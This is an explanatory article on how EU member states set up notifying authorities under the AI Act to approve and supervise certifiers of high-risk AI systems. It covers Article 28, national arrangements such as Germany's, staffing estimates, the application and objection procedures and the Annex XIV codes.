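# Notifying authorities under the EU AI Act

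## What a notifying authority does and when the AI Act needs one

A notifying authority is the national body that decides which organisations are competent and independent enough to certify products under European Union law, and then supervises them. Member states have long had such authorities for lifts, medical devices and many other goods. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends the role to high-risk AI systems. These are systems that form a safety part of certain products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or that have one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification or the selection of job applicants. The notifying authority leaves the examination of AI systems to the organisations it has approved.

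### The chain of control

A lift manufacturer has to show that its product meets the legal safety requirements, a process known as conformity assessment, and an independent organisation checks the result. In the Netherlands that organisation may be Liftinstituut, which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) mentions as an example of a specialist certifier. Before such an organisation can do this work under EU law, its country's notifying authority has to assess it and then notify it, which means reporting it to the European Commission and the other member states as a body authorised for lifts. It then becomes a "notified body", and its certificates are valid throughout the EU.

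Each party in the chain answers to the next. The notified body can refuse the manufacturer a certificate or suspend one it has issued. The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification. The Commission investigates when it doubts a notified body's competence, and can request corrective measures from the member state that notified it. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out all these powers. The AI Act follows the same pattern but replaces the manufacturer with a "provider", which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

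### Private certifiers and mutual trust

The Decision is one half of the New Legislative Framework, the common EU model for product safety laws. It consists of template provisions for use in each product law, which keeps the laws consistent, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains. Legislators are not legally required to use the templates; the recitals record only a "clear political commitment". The other half, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), applies directly and governs accreditation.

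Under this model, a product law sets essential requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer must prove compliance because it knows the design best. Legislators require an outside check only where they think the risk calls for one, and they choose it from a set of procedures that range from least to most stringent. The model therefore relies much more on specialists who sell assessments than on a state inspectorate that approves every product. The Decision does not reserve this work for private firms. It requires a body to have legal personality and be independent of the product it assesses, but in practice notified bodies are typically private certification companies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a range from the German and Austrian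 TÜV groups, with thousands of employees, to specialists like Liftinstituut.

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. The Decision has some rules that address this directly, such as the rule that assessors' pay must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that outsiders know little about what notified bodies do, particularly because these bodies outsource so often. Much therefore depends on the state that notified the body.

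A notified body may offer its services throughout the Union, so a lenient authority in one state affects buyers in all of them. The recitals to the 2008 Decision acknowledge that the earlier criteria had not produced a uniformly high level of performance. The Decision set obligatory requirements for the bodies, as well as requirements for the notifying authorities. Before a new body starts work, the Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the notification rests on an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not.

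### Accreditation, notification and market surveillance

Accreditation attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent. A national accreditation body examines whether it has the technical knowledge and experience for a given kind of assessment. According to the recitals to Regulation 765/2008, each member state should have no more than one such body, the bodies should not compete with each other inside the Union, and peers from other countries should regularly evaluate each one. One certificate should then be enough for the whole Union. The accreditation body exercises public authority even if it is legally a private organisation.

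Notification is a legal act by the state. An accredited certifier cannot act as a notified body for lifts until a state has notified it for lifts. A state may also notify a body that has no accreditation certificate. The legislators made accreditation the preferred evidence of competence, but under the Decision an authority may evaluate the applicant itself if it sends the Commission and the other states documents that prove the applicant's competence and describe how it will be regularly monitored. The objection period is longer in that case, presumably because the other states have to rely on a single authority's judgement.

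Market surveillance begins later and concerns the product. A market surveillance authority checks lifts or AI systems that are already on sale, and can order their withdrawal or recall. If a product fails the check, the authority informs the notified body concerned. According to EPRS, Regulation 765/2008 originally covered market surveillance too, but legislators moved it to a separate regulation in 2019. The Commission has since planned to bring the product rules together in a European Product Act. According to a March 2026 document from the European Parliament (2026), the Commission was expected to propose a revision of the New Legislative Framework in the third quarter of that year. The revision could change the template for the AI Act's rules on notifying authorities.

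### What the AI Act copied and what it added

Those rules are in Article 28 of the Act. The table shows the Decision's model provisions next to the article's first seven paragraphs, as they appear on the European Commission's *Article 28* page.

| Subject | Decision of 2008 | Article 28 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number and tasks | A notifying authority sets up and carries out procedures for assessment, notification and monitoring (R14(1)) | At least one authority, with the same tasks plus "designation"; the authorities of all member states develop the procedures in cooperation (paragraph 1) |
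| Role of the accreditation body | The state may give it assessment and monitoring (R14(2)) | Same (paragraph 2) |
| Delegation to a non-governmental body | Possible for assessment, notification or monitoring, on conditions; the authority keeps full responsibility (R14(3) and (4)) | No counterpart |
| Impartiality | No conflict of interest with conformity assessment bodies; objective and impartial work (R15(1) and (2)) | Same, in one paragraph (paragraph 3) |
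| Separation of roles | Those who assess a body do not decide on its notification (R15(3)) | Same (paragraph 4) |
| Commercial activity | No conformity assessment services, and no consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis (R15(4)) | Same (paragraph 5) |
| Confidentiality | Duty to protect information (R15(5)) | Same, with a reference to the Act's own confidentiality rules (paragraph 6) |
| Staff | A sufficient number of competent people (R15(6)) | An adequate number, with the expertise their function needs "where applicable"; the examples given are information technology, AI and law, and law here extends to supervising fundamental rights (paragraph 7) |
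| Informing the Commission | States report their procedures and any changes; the Commission publishes them (R16) | No counterpart |

Paragraphs 2 to 6 are close to a copy. The main addition is the list of fields in paragraph 7, which makes sense given what AI certifiers have to check. A lift certifier deals with brakes, cables and doors, while the requirements for high-risk AI concern bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the AI Act in July 2026, list these concerns. An authority has to judge, for example, whether a certifier would notice that a face recognition system fails more often for some ethnic groups than for others, so it needs people who understand the testing and people who understand discrimination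 law.

The phrases "where applicable" and "in fields such as" in paragraph 7 leave the authority a lot of discretion, and the paragraph sets no minimum number of staff. A state with a single AI specialist in its notifying authority could probably argue that it complies.

Article 28 leaves out the Decision's rules for non-governmental bodies that take on the authority's tasks. Under the Decision, such a body had to be a legal entity, meet the same requirements on impartiality, confidentiality and staff, and have arrangements to cover its liabilities. Article 28 mentions only the accreditation body, and only for assessment and monitoring, so the decision to notify most likely has to stay with the authority. Article 28 also omits the sentence that made the authority fully responsible for a delegate's work, which could cause problems in a state whose accreditation body is a private organisation.

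Article 28 requires notifying authorities to develop their procedures jointly, rather than report them to the Commission. Working jointly should make national practices more alike. But this duty does not oblige anyone to publish the procedures, so applicants and researchers may find it harder to compare authorities.

### When an AI system needs a notified body

How much work a notifying authority has depends on Article 43 of the Act, which sets out how each kind of high-risk system must be assessed before it goes on the market. Most uses listed in Annex III don't require a notified body. For points 2 to 8, which include hiring, education and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system through "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission may later extend third-party assessment to these uses, but it must consider whether notified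 bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of them could become a reason to keep self-assessment.

Biometric systems, point 1 of Annex III, are the exception. The group consists of remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission adopts), may choose between internal control and a notified body. It has to use a notified body in these cases:

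- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist in place of a missing standard and the provider has not applied them;
- the standard came out with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

AI systems in regulated products are assessed under the product's own law. In a lift, for example, an AI system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. The 2026 amendment excluded systems that serve only performance or convenience, such as one that only shortens waiting times, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If lift law requires the manufacturer to use a notified body, that body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment, along with the provider's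 quality management system.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amending regulation clarifies that including high-risk AI does not by itself force a manufacturer into third-party assessment. But as long as the AI standards and specifications are missing, the option is hard to use, and more products will need a notified body than the product laws alone would require. The amendment also reduced the work, because machinery now follows its own law for most purposes, which leaves eleven product laws in the relevant part of Annex I.

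A high-risk system that has already been assessed needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified, according to the European Commission's text of Article 43. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### The objection of 2021

When the Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that it devoted pages to AI-specific notified bodies but required one in almost no situation. Providers could assess most standalone systems themselves. Biometric identification was the exception, but only until harmonised standards existed, and the Commission hoped they would exist before the Act applied. Products would go to the notified bodies that already existed under their own laws. AI-specific notified bodies might therefore never be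 necessary. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this as a drawback, because certifiers also explain rules to companies and tell regulators and standard-setters what is going wrong.

The prediction still holds for most of Annex III. For biometrics, it depended on the standards being ready before the high-risk rules applied, and in July 2026 the legislators gave the standards' delay as one reason for postponing those rules. A provider of a biometric system will need a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications are ready when the rules apply. If they are ready, the provider can avoid using a notified body by applying them in full, so the prediction could still come true for biometrics.

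The objection is weakest for products. The 2024 text let existing notified bodies check the AI requirements if the authorities had already assessed certain points of their independence and competence under the product law. The 2026 amendment kept that power but required these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Certifiers of lifts and medical devices will therefore need an AI Act designation to keep assessing products with high-risk AI. Most applicants to the notifying authorities will probably be these established certifiers, and few will be firms that work only on AI.

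### Assessors without a notifying authority

No notifying authority oversees the assessor when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or the EU's own institutions are to use a biometric system that needs third-party assessment. The European Commission's text of Article 43 makes the market surveillance authority the notified body in these cases. For the EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. Because the law assigns the role, nobody assesses the authority's competence first and no other member state can object. The authority also certifies systems that it must later supervise. The outside check on the assessor is weakest for these uses, which are among the most intrusive in the Act. Other police and migration uses in Annex III go through internal control, with no outside assessor.

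National notifying authorities still vet the bodies that assess systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's own AI department, so these systems are not quite a second exception. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Where these systems need third-party assessment before they reach the market, the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744 make the Commission responsible for it, and the amended Article 75 requires the Commission to entrust the work to notified bodies designated under the Act. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, the provider pays it directly, and the Commission can end the arrangement at once if the work is inadequate. The systems that need this assessment are chiefly biometric and probably few, since most product-related systems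 stay outside the AI Office's remit and most other Annex III uses need no third party.

### Dates

The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the requirements that notified bodies will check apply later. The 2026 amendment moved these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It did not postpone Article 43, but until those dates there are no binding requirements to assess a system against.

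Not every system will need a certificate on the first day. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

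## Setting up and staffing the authority

Article 70 of the Act required each member state to designate or establish at least one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. States can appoint any kind of public entity, according to *The AI Act*, an overview of national duties by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Some have picked a minister, others a telecoms regulator or a digital agency. Each state must also decide whether its authority will examine certifiers itself, and whether it will cover every kind of high-risk AI system or share them with other authorities.

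### Who examines the certifiers

An authority that does everything itself gets to know its applicants, so an official who has read a certifier's test procedures will find it easier to judge a later complaint about that certifier. This works for a regulator with its own engineers, but a ministry is more likely to have lawyers and policy staff, and would have to recruit AI specialists for what may be only a few applications a year.

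Alternatively, Article 28(2) lets the state leave assessment and monitoring to the national accreditation body. Accreditors examine laboratories and certifiers every day and are independent of the ministry's industrial policy. The notifying authority still decides whether to notify a body, but it needs only enough knowledge to recognise a weak assessment. However, an accreditor may know how to check a laboratory's test methods but be unable to tell whether its staff understand discrimination law. If the ministry cannot tell either, neither institution has the fundamental-rights expertise that Article 28(7) mentions.

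Hungary's government made the existing National Accreditation Authority the notifying authority as well, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker of national designations, last updated on 17 June 2026. This avoids a handover between two institutions, but it also means that the body that issues an accreditation decides whether it is good enough, without a second opinion from another institution.

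### One authority or several

Denmark's law names a single notifying authority, the Agency for Digital Government. The agency also coordinates market surveillance and is the "single point of contact", the market surveillance authority that the public, other states and the EU can turn to. Ireland appointed four notifying authorities in 2025: the enterprise minister, the transport minister, the health products regulator and the communications regulator. The Future of Life Institute reports that Ireland planned a National AI Office to coordinate its many authorities.

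In the Danish model, applicants deal with one agency, and the state can put its few AI specialists there. However, the agency has no particular knowledge of lifts or pacemakers. In the Irish model, which has four authorities, the health products regulator knows medical devices but may know little about machine learning, and the authorities can judge the same evidence differently.

The Act favours the sectoral model for AI in regulated products. Under Article 28(9), the authority that notifies bodies under a product law also by default handles unified applications, in which a certifier seeks designation under both that law and the AI Act. A certifier of medical devices can therefore stay with its existing authority. No product law covers biometric systems as such, so a state has to choose another authority to handle them.

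The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, has a standing sub-group to limit differences in practice among notifying authorities. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* describes its membership. The sub-group may help, but the Board can only advise and coordinate, as Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

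### Germany's division of labour

Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*). Section 3 of the law (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) gives the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, a smaller role than that of the country's notifying authority for AI, which is how many summaries describe it.

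| AI systems in | Notifying authority | Who assesses and monitors certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment | Bundesnetzagentur | Whoever already does so under radio equipment law |
| Medical devices | ZLG, a joint office of the federal states | Whoever already does so under medical device law |
| Cableways | Authorities that the federal states choose | Whoever already does so under cableway law |
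| Other products in Section A of Annex I | The existing authority for that product | Whoever already does so for that product |
| Biometrics | BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, for now | DAkkS, the national accreditation body |

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page confirms its role for radio equipment, and BVMed, the medical technology industry association, describes the role of ZLG. The BSI has the biometrics task only until Germany names its market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That authority will then take over.

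If a certifier in Munich wants to assess face recognition systems, DAkkS examines its staff and methods. The BSI then decides whether the certifier meets the Act's requirements, and it can attach conditions or a time limit to its approval. For help with technical questions, DAkkS and the BSI can each consult a new competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur or the Act's scientific panel, a pool of independent experts chosen by the Commission. The centre advises notifying authorities and DAkkS on complex decisions and is meant to keep their answers to general legal questions consistent.

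The German government sent parliament a bill in March, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026). In it, the government argues for using existing authorities because they know their sectors and because new ones would force companies to deal with two structures for one product. For market surveillance of police and migration systems, however, it warns against dividing the work. It argues that AI specialists will be scarce, and that several authorities would compete for them and build up the same skills separately.

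That warning also applies to notification, which the law does divide. The competence centre is the remedy, but it gives expert support only on request, and an official who doesn't notice that an applicant's bias testing is poor will not think to ask.

### Keeping the assessor away from the decision

For biometrics, Germany meets the separation rule in Article 28(4) automatically, because DAkkS assesses and the BSI decides. An authority that does both needs at least two competent people for every file. This is a burden for a small state, where the person deciding may have to sign off on a technical matter that only the assessor understands.

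In *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a letter of 25 June to the member states' representatives, the European Commission asked each state to describe how its notifying authority separates assessors from decision-makers and avoids conflicts of interest with certifiers. It also asked whether the state had delegated assessment and monitoring to its accreditation body.

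Article 28(5) forbids the authority to sell consultancy or to do a certifier's work. An authority that had helped a certifier write its procedures would find it hard to reject them later, and one that certified products would be supervising its own competitors. The rule matters most for agencies that have their own technical service. The Czech and Slovak drafts both propose an office for standards, metrology and testing, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such an office may have to give up any testing that a notified body could offer. The Act still allows notifying authorities to give small firms and start-ups free guidance on how to apply it.

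Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* lists the European Data Protection Supervisor as the notifying authority and market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use. The Supervisor is also the institutions' notified body for biometrics. If that listing is right, one office holds all three roles, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on notifying authorities doing a certifier's work. This may rarely matter, since the Supervisor will have few, if any, outside certifiers to notify.

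The same conflict could arise in a member state whose notifying authority also supervises police AI, because the supervisor acts as the notified body for police biometrics. Germany has avoided this: the BSI is the notifying authority, while an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises biometric systems used for law enforcement, except those of the federal states' own public bodies.

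### How many people are enough

Article 70(3) requires more expertise than Article 28(7). The authority's permanent staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and laws. Neither article sets a minimum number of staff.

Under Article 70(6), member states themselves report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, and new ones are due every two years after that. In Germany the digital ministry writes the report, so the government assesses its own budget decisions. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

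The German bill includes rare figures on the yearly cost and working time of each task, as estimated by the German federal government. The post counts below are based on 96,000 minutes a year per post, the ratio implied by the bill's own figures. For example, the federal institute for occupational safety gets five posts for 480,000 minutes.

| Task | Agency | Cost per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
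| Notification | Bundesnetzagentur | €108,000 | 1.0 |
| Notification | BSI | €87,000 | 0.9 |
| Competence centre | Bundesnetzagentur | €433,000 | 4.0 |
| Market surveillance | Bundesnetzagentur | €5.8 million, of which €4.1 million is not for staff | 17.8 |

Notification gets about two federal posts, out of 43 planned for the Bundesnetzagentur and 13 for the BSI. It accounts for €195,000, or 0.4%, of the €49 million that the law was expected to cost all German authorities each year.

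Two posts could be enough for the decisions alone, because DAkkS does most of the assessment work for biometrics and there may be few applicants. But nobody can be an expert in all the fields that Article 70 lists, and if the Bundesnetzagentur assesses radio equipment certifiers itself, it has to split its single post between an assessor and a decision-maker.

The estimate also has gaps. It puts the federal states' cost of notification at zero, although ZLG, which handles medical devices, is their joint office. It has no line for DAkkS, perhaps because applicants pay for accreditation. The officials who supplied the figures found them hard to estimate because they had no comparable earlier task to go by, and the government expects to revise them. The bill was drafted before the January 2028 deadline was set for existing notified bodies to apply for designation. Many of them may apply at about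 the same time, which a yearly average would not show.

Specialist expertise is in shorter supply than posts. The German government concedes in the bill that agency staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialist knowledge of particular areas of AI, and that the competence centre will need outside experts to understand the Act's general requirements. Funding is also uncertain. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the government planned no further posts for the agency's services and platforms area, despite its new tasks under the AI Act and other digital laws, and that the shortfall against the calculated staffing need was now huge. If the notification post belongs to that area, existing staff will have to do the work.

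### How many states have an authority

Published figures on designation differ because they count different things.

| Date | Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Pinto | States with public plans or designations, including unofficial drafts | 14 of 27 |
| September 2025 | Euronews | Single points of contact that the Commission had made public | 7 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Single points of contact on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
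| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | States that had designated both a notifying and a market surveillance authority | 9 of 27 |

The Commission's list of single points of contact is a poor guide to which states have designated notifying authorities, because a single point of contact is a market surveillance authority. In September 2025, the list had seven states, including Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain (Euronews, 2025). Nine months later, those three still had only a proposal or recommendation for a notifying authority. Denmark was not among the seven, although its law designating both kinds of authority had been in force since 2 August.

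In the Future of Life Institute's tracker, nine states (Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia) have 19 notifying authorities between them. Slovenia has five, Finland and Ireland have four each, and the other six have one each. Germany's July law brings the number of states to at least ten. By June, eleven of the remaining states had appointed one kind of authority or at least had a plan, and six had appointed neither kind: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

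These numbers are hard to reconcile with the best-known study of the subject, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), which found that states were centralising notification and fragmenting market surveillance. Pinto compared the plans of 14 states, using laws, drafts, government announcements, press articles and legal blogs collected from February to July 2025, often with machine translation. Nine states named a single notifying authority, while the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to thirteen per state.

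Much of the material was provisional. A minor party had written the Bulgarian plan, and the German one was an unofficial draft from before the 2025 election. Pinto's counting rule matters more, because it left out authorities that already notify bodies under a product law unless the national AI law or draft named them. Germany's final law gives the task to all such authorities without naming most of them, so the rule would exclude a large part of its system. France similarly plans to extend the remit of its existing notifying authorities, and a Dutch draft of April 2026 gives ten sectoral authorities both roles.

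Notification is therefore probably less centralised than the study suggests, though the contrast with market surveillance holds in some states. Ireland, for example, has four notifying authorities and 15 market surveillance authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page, the Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that has failed to designate a market surveillance authority. A missing notifying authority has a more immediate effect on certifiers, because they must apply in the state where they are established. A certifier in Vienna or Brussels therefore had nowhere to apply as of June 2026. Once another member state has a notified body, AI providers in those cities can hire it, and local certifiers would lose that business.

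## Assessing an applicant and notifying it

Articles 29 to 32 of the Act cover the process from a certifier's application to its notification, and Article 31 sets the requirements it must meet. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes these articles as amended.

### The application and its evidence

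The applicant describes the assessment work it wants to do, the types of AI system it claims to understand, and the "modules" (the standard assessment procedures of EU product law) it will use. It also attaches its accreditation certificate, if it has one. The certificate must attest that the applicant meets the requirements of Article 31, so a general certificate for a testing laboratory would cover only part of what the authority needs to know.

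An applicant without an accreditation certificate must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify its compliance and monitor it later. The authority then does the work an accreditor would otherwise do. It will probably want to see staff qualifications, test procedures and sample reports.

A body already designated under another EU law must include the valid documents from that designation in its application, and the authority may use them to speed up its assessment. For example, a lift certifier's documents can show that it is independent and well run, but not that it can test a neural network.

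Articles 29 and 30 set no deadline for the notifying authority to decide on an application. The objection periods begin only after notification, so an applicant may wait much longer for its national authority to decide than for the rest of the Union's objection period to end.

### Independence, competence and staff

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. The ban also covers consultancy that might compromise the body's judgement. A firm whose main business is preparing providers for the AI Act would therefore have to give up much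 of that work before it could certify their systems.

This could make recruitment difficult, because many people who know how to test AI systems work for companies that build them. A certifier can hire such a person, but they can't work for a developer at the same time. The authority has to check side jobs and consultancy contracts as well as who owns the certifier.

Article 31(11) requires a notified body to have "permanent availability" of enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and of data. This seems to allow specialists on contract. The body may also subcontract tests if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for them and needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. An applicant therefore can't rely on outside experts alone. An authority could, for example, test the applicant's own staff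 by giving them a flawed test report and seeing whether they find the flaws.

The applicant also needs legal personality, suitable cybersecurity and procedures to protect confidential information. It must have liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. It must also take part in the coordination group for notified bodies and keep up with the relevant standards.

Established certifiers will find some of this familiar. BSI (2026), a certification group with a notified body for medical devices, accepts in its position paper on the draft amendment that sectoral law already has similar rules on independence, impartiality and integrity. The new work is testing datasets, looking for bias, checking logs and judging human oversight of AI systems. BSI points out that Annex VII of the Act requires a notified body to carry out adequate tests itself where appropriate, so an applicant needs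 the means to run tests as well as people who can interpret a provider's results.

The draft amendment would have dropped the dataset tests for AI in regulated products. BSI objected that bias and gaps in the data could then go undetected, and the final Article 43(3) includes the tests. A notifying authority therefore has to check that a certifier of medical devices or lifts can carry them out.

### Standards and guidance for judging assessors

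Under Article 32, an applicant that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Article 31 requirements those standards cover. The authority can still reject the applicant if it has evidence against the presumption.

Accreditors can use general standards: ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that audit management systems, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. None of these fits an assessment under Annex VII perfectly, because it combines an audit of the provider's quality management system with an examination of the AI system's technical documentation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between the procedure and the requirements on the body that carries it out.

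None of the three was written for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, was written for AI, but it applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, which are how a company organises its AI work. A body could be good at certifying those systems and still be unable to measure the error rate of a face recognition system. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have also been working on a framework for AI conformity assessment.

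The Commission has planned guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and on the designation procedure. BSI was still asking for clear guidance to notifying authorities in 2026, while the amendment was under negotiation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published competence requirements for notified bodies under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to CADE's *ENISA outlines competence requirements for Cyber Resilience Act notified bodies*. These could serve as a model for AI. Without similar requirements, one authority might accept a few training courses as proof of competence while another asks for years of practical testing.

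### Notification and objections

An authority may notify only a conformity assessment body that meets the requirements of Article 31. It submits the notification through the Commission's electronic tool and includes the attestation of competence and full details of the conformity assessment activities, the modules and the types of AI system concerned.

The Act keeps the 2008 Decision's rules for bodies without an accreditation certificate. The authority sends extra evidence, and the period for objections is two months instead of two weeks. If somebody objects, the Commission must begin consulting the states concerned and the body without delay. It then decides whether the authorisation is justified, but the Act sets no time limit for this decision.

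Two weeks is little time for an authority with one or two AI specialists, who may have to read several foreign notifications as well as assess their own applicants. In most accredited cases the other states will probably rely on the certificate, so the first assessment matters more than one might expect given their right to object.

### What the codes mean

A notification must specify which AI systems the body may assess. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), added Annex XIV, which lists codes for this purpose. The codes below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIV* page.

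| Family | Subject | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that covers the AI system | 0102 to 0112, one for each law in Section A of Annex I; for example, 0104 for lifts and 0111 for medical devices |
| AIB | Biometric systems | 0201 remote identification; 0202 categorisation; 0203 emotion recognition |
| AIH | The underlying technology | 0101 symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation; 0201 structured data; 0202 signals and audio; 0203 text; 0204 images and video; 0205 systems that learn from their environment; 0301 generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models; 0401 other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

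The AIP series starts at 0102 because machinery, the first law on the original list, has moved to Section B. AIP and AIB codes are "vertical", meaning they identify the product or use. AIH codes are "horizontal" and combine with either. A certifier of medical devices may understand software that reads scans but know nothing about software that writes clinical reports. With AIH codes, an authority can approve that certifier only for software that reads scans.

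However, Annex XIV only lists the names of the codes and sets no test for getting one, so each authority has to decide what counts as competence in, say, image and video systems. A body that later wants another code must go through the application and notification procedures again, because Article 36 applies them to extensions of scope.

The Commission can add, remove or move codes by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block within three months. The Commission has this power for five years from 27 July 2026, and it renews automatically unless either institution objects.

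### Two applications side by side

Suppose that an established medical device certifier with no accreditation certificate wants to assess software that looks for tumours in scans. A new company with a certificate wants to assess systems that identify people in video from public places. Their notifying authorities both send notifications on 1 March 2027.

| | Medical image reading | Remote biometric identification |
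|---|---|---|
| Codes | AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 | AIB 0201 and AIH 0204 |
| Main evidence | Full documentation of compliance with Article 31 | Accreditation certificate attesting compliance with Article 31 |
| Earlier designations | Valid documents from its medical device designation | None |
| Who examines competence | The notifying authority, or an accreditor if the state has given it that task | The accreditor; the notifying authority reviews the result |
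| What goes to the other states | Details of the scope, proof of competence and the monitoring arrangements | Details of the scope and the certificate |
| Period for objections | Two months, to 1 May 2027 | Two weeks, to 15 March 2027 |

The older body waits longer because it has no accreditation certificate, although it has probably certified devices for many years. The new company waits only two weeks, but it already spent time getting accredited, so its whole path to the market is not necessarily quicker.

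Both applicants claim AIH 0204, but the authority should ask them different questions. The medical certifier needs to know whether a model still finds tumours when a hospital uses a different scanner, and whether it misses more of them in some groups of patients. The biometric certifier has to test how often a system identifies the wrong person in poor light or in a crowd. Experience with medical scans would not qualify a body to assess street cameras, so the horizontal code is useful only together with a vertical one.

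### Claims about generative and agentic AI

An applicant for AIH 0301 is harder to assess. A tester can compare an image classifier's answer with a known diagnosis, but a generative system that drafts medical reports can word a correct answer in many ways and can give a different one when asked again. The applicant has to show how it samples such answers, who marks them and how many errors it would tolerate.

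The authority also needs to understand how these systems depend on suppliers. The company that sells the report-writing system may have built it on another company's general-purpose model. The Act requires a written agreement that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, but a certifier should know what to ask for and what to do when the supplier changes the model. The European Commission's workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence of people who evaluate models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators are not notified bodies, but notifying authorities face similar questions.

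The scope of AIH 0401 is less certain. It covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", including agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and often use other software. But many agents run on general-purpose models, so they also fall under AIH 0301. A careful authority would require both codes for such agents.

The assessor has to examine the steps an agent took, the tools it could use and whether it stayed within its permissions, because a good final answer is not enough evidence of safety. The assessor also needs a test environment that resembles the real one but prevents mistakes from causing damage in the real one. An authority that cannot judge such an environment should get outside help before it approves the claim.

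AIH 0401 also covers technologies that may not exist when the body applies, so no applicant can prove competence in all of them. The authority could state in the notification which technologies it has examined, since Article 30 requires details of the types of AI concerned.

### One application for two laws

A certifier that files a unified application under Article 28(8) also undergoes a single assessment for the AI Act and the product law. The two authorities must cooperate on the assessment and avoid unnecessary duplication. The procedure is available only where the product law provides for it, and bodies already designated under that law can use it too.

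BSI objected to the draft because some laws in Section A have no procedure for a joint application. Its example is the Medical Devices Regulation, whose Article 38(2) requires an applicant to specify assessment activities "as defined in this Regulation". That wording does not forbid a joint application, but the objection still holds because Article 28(8) applies only if the product law provides for one. The European Parliament and Council kept this condition. Recital 17 of their regulation mentions medical devices as an example but repeats the condition in the same sentence.

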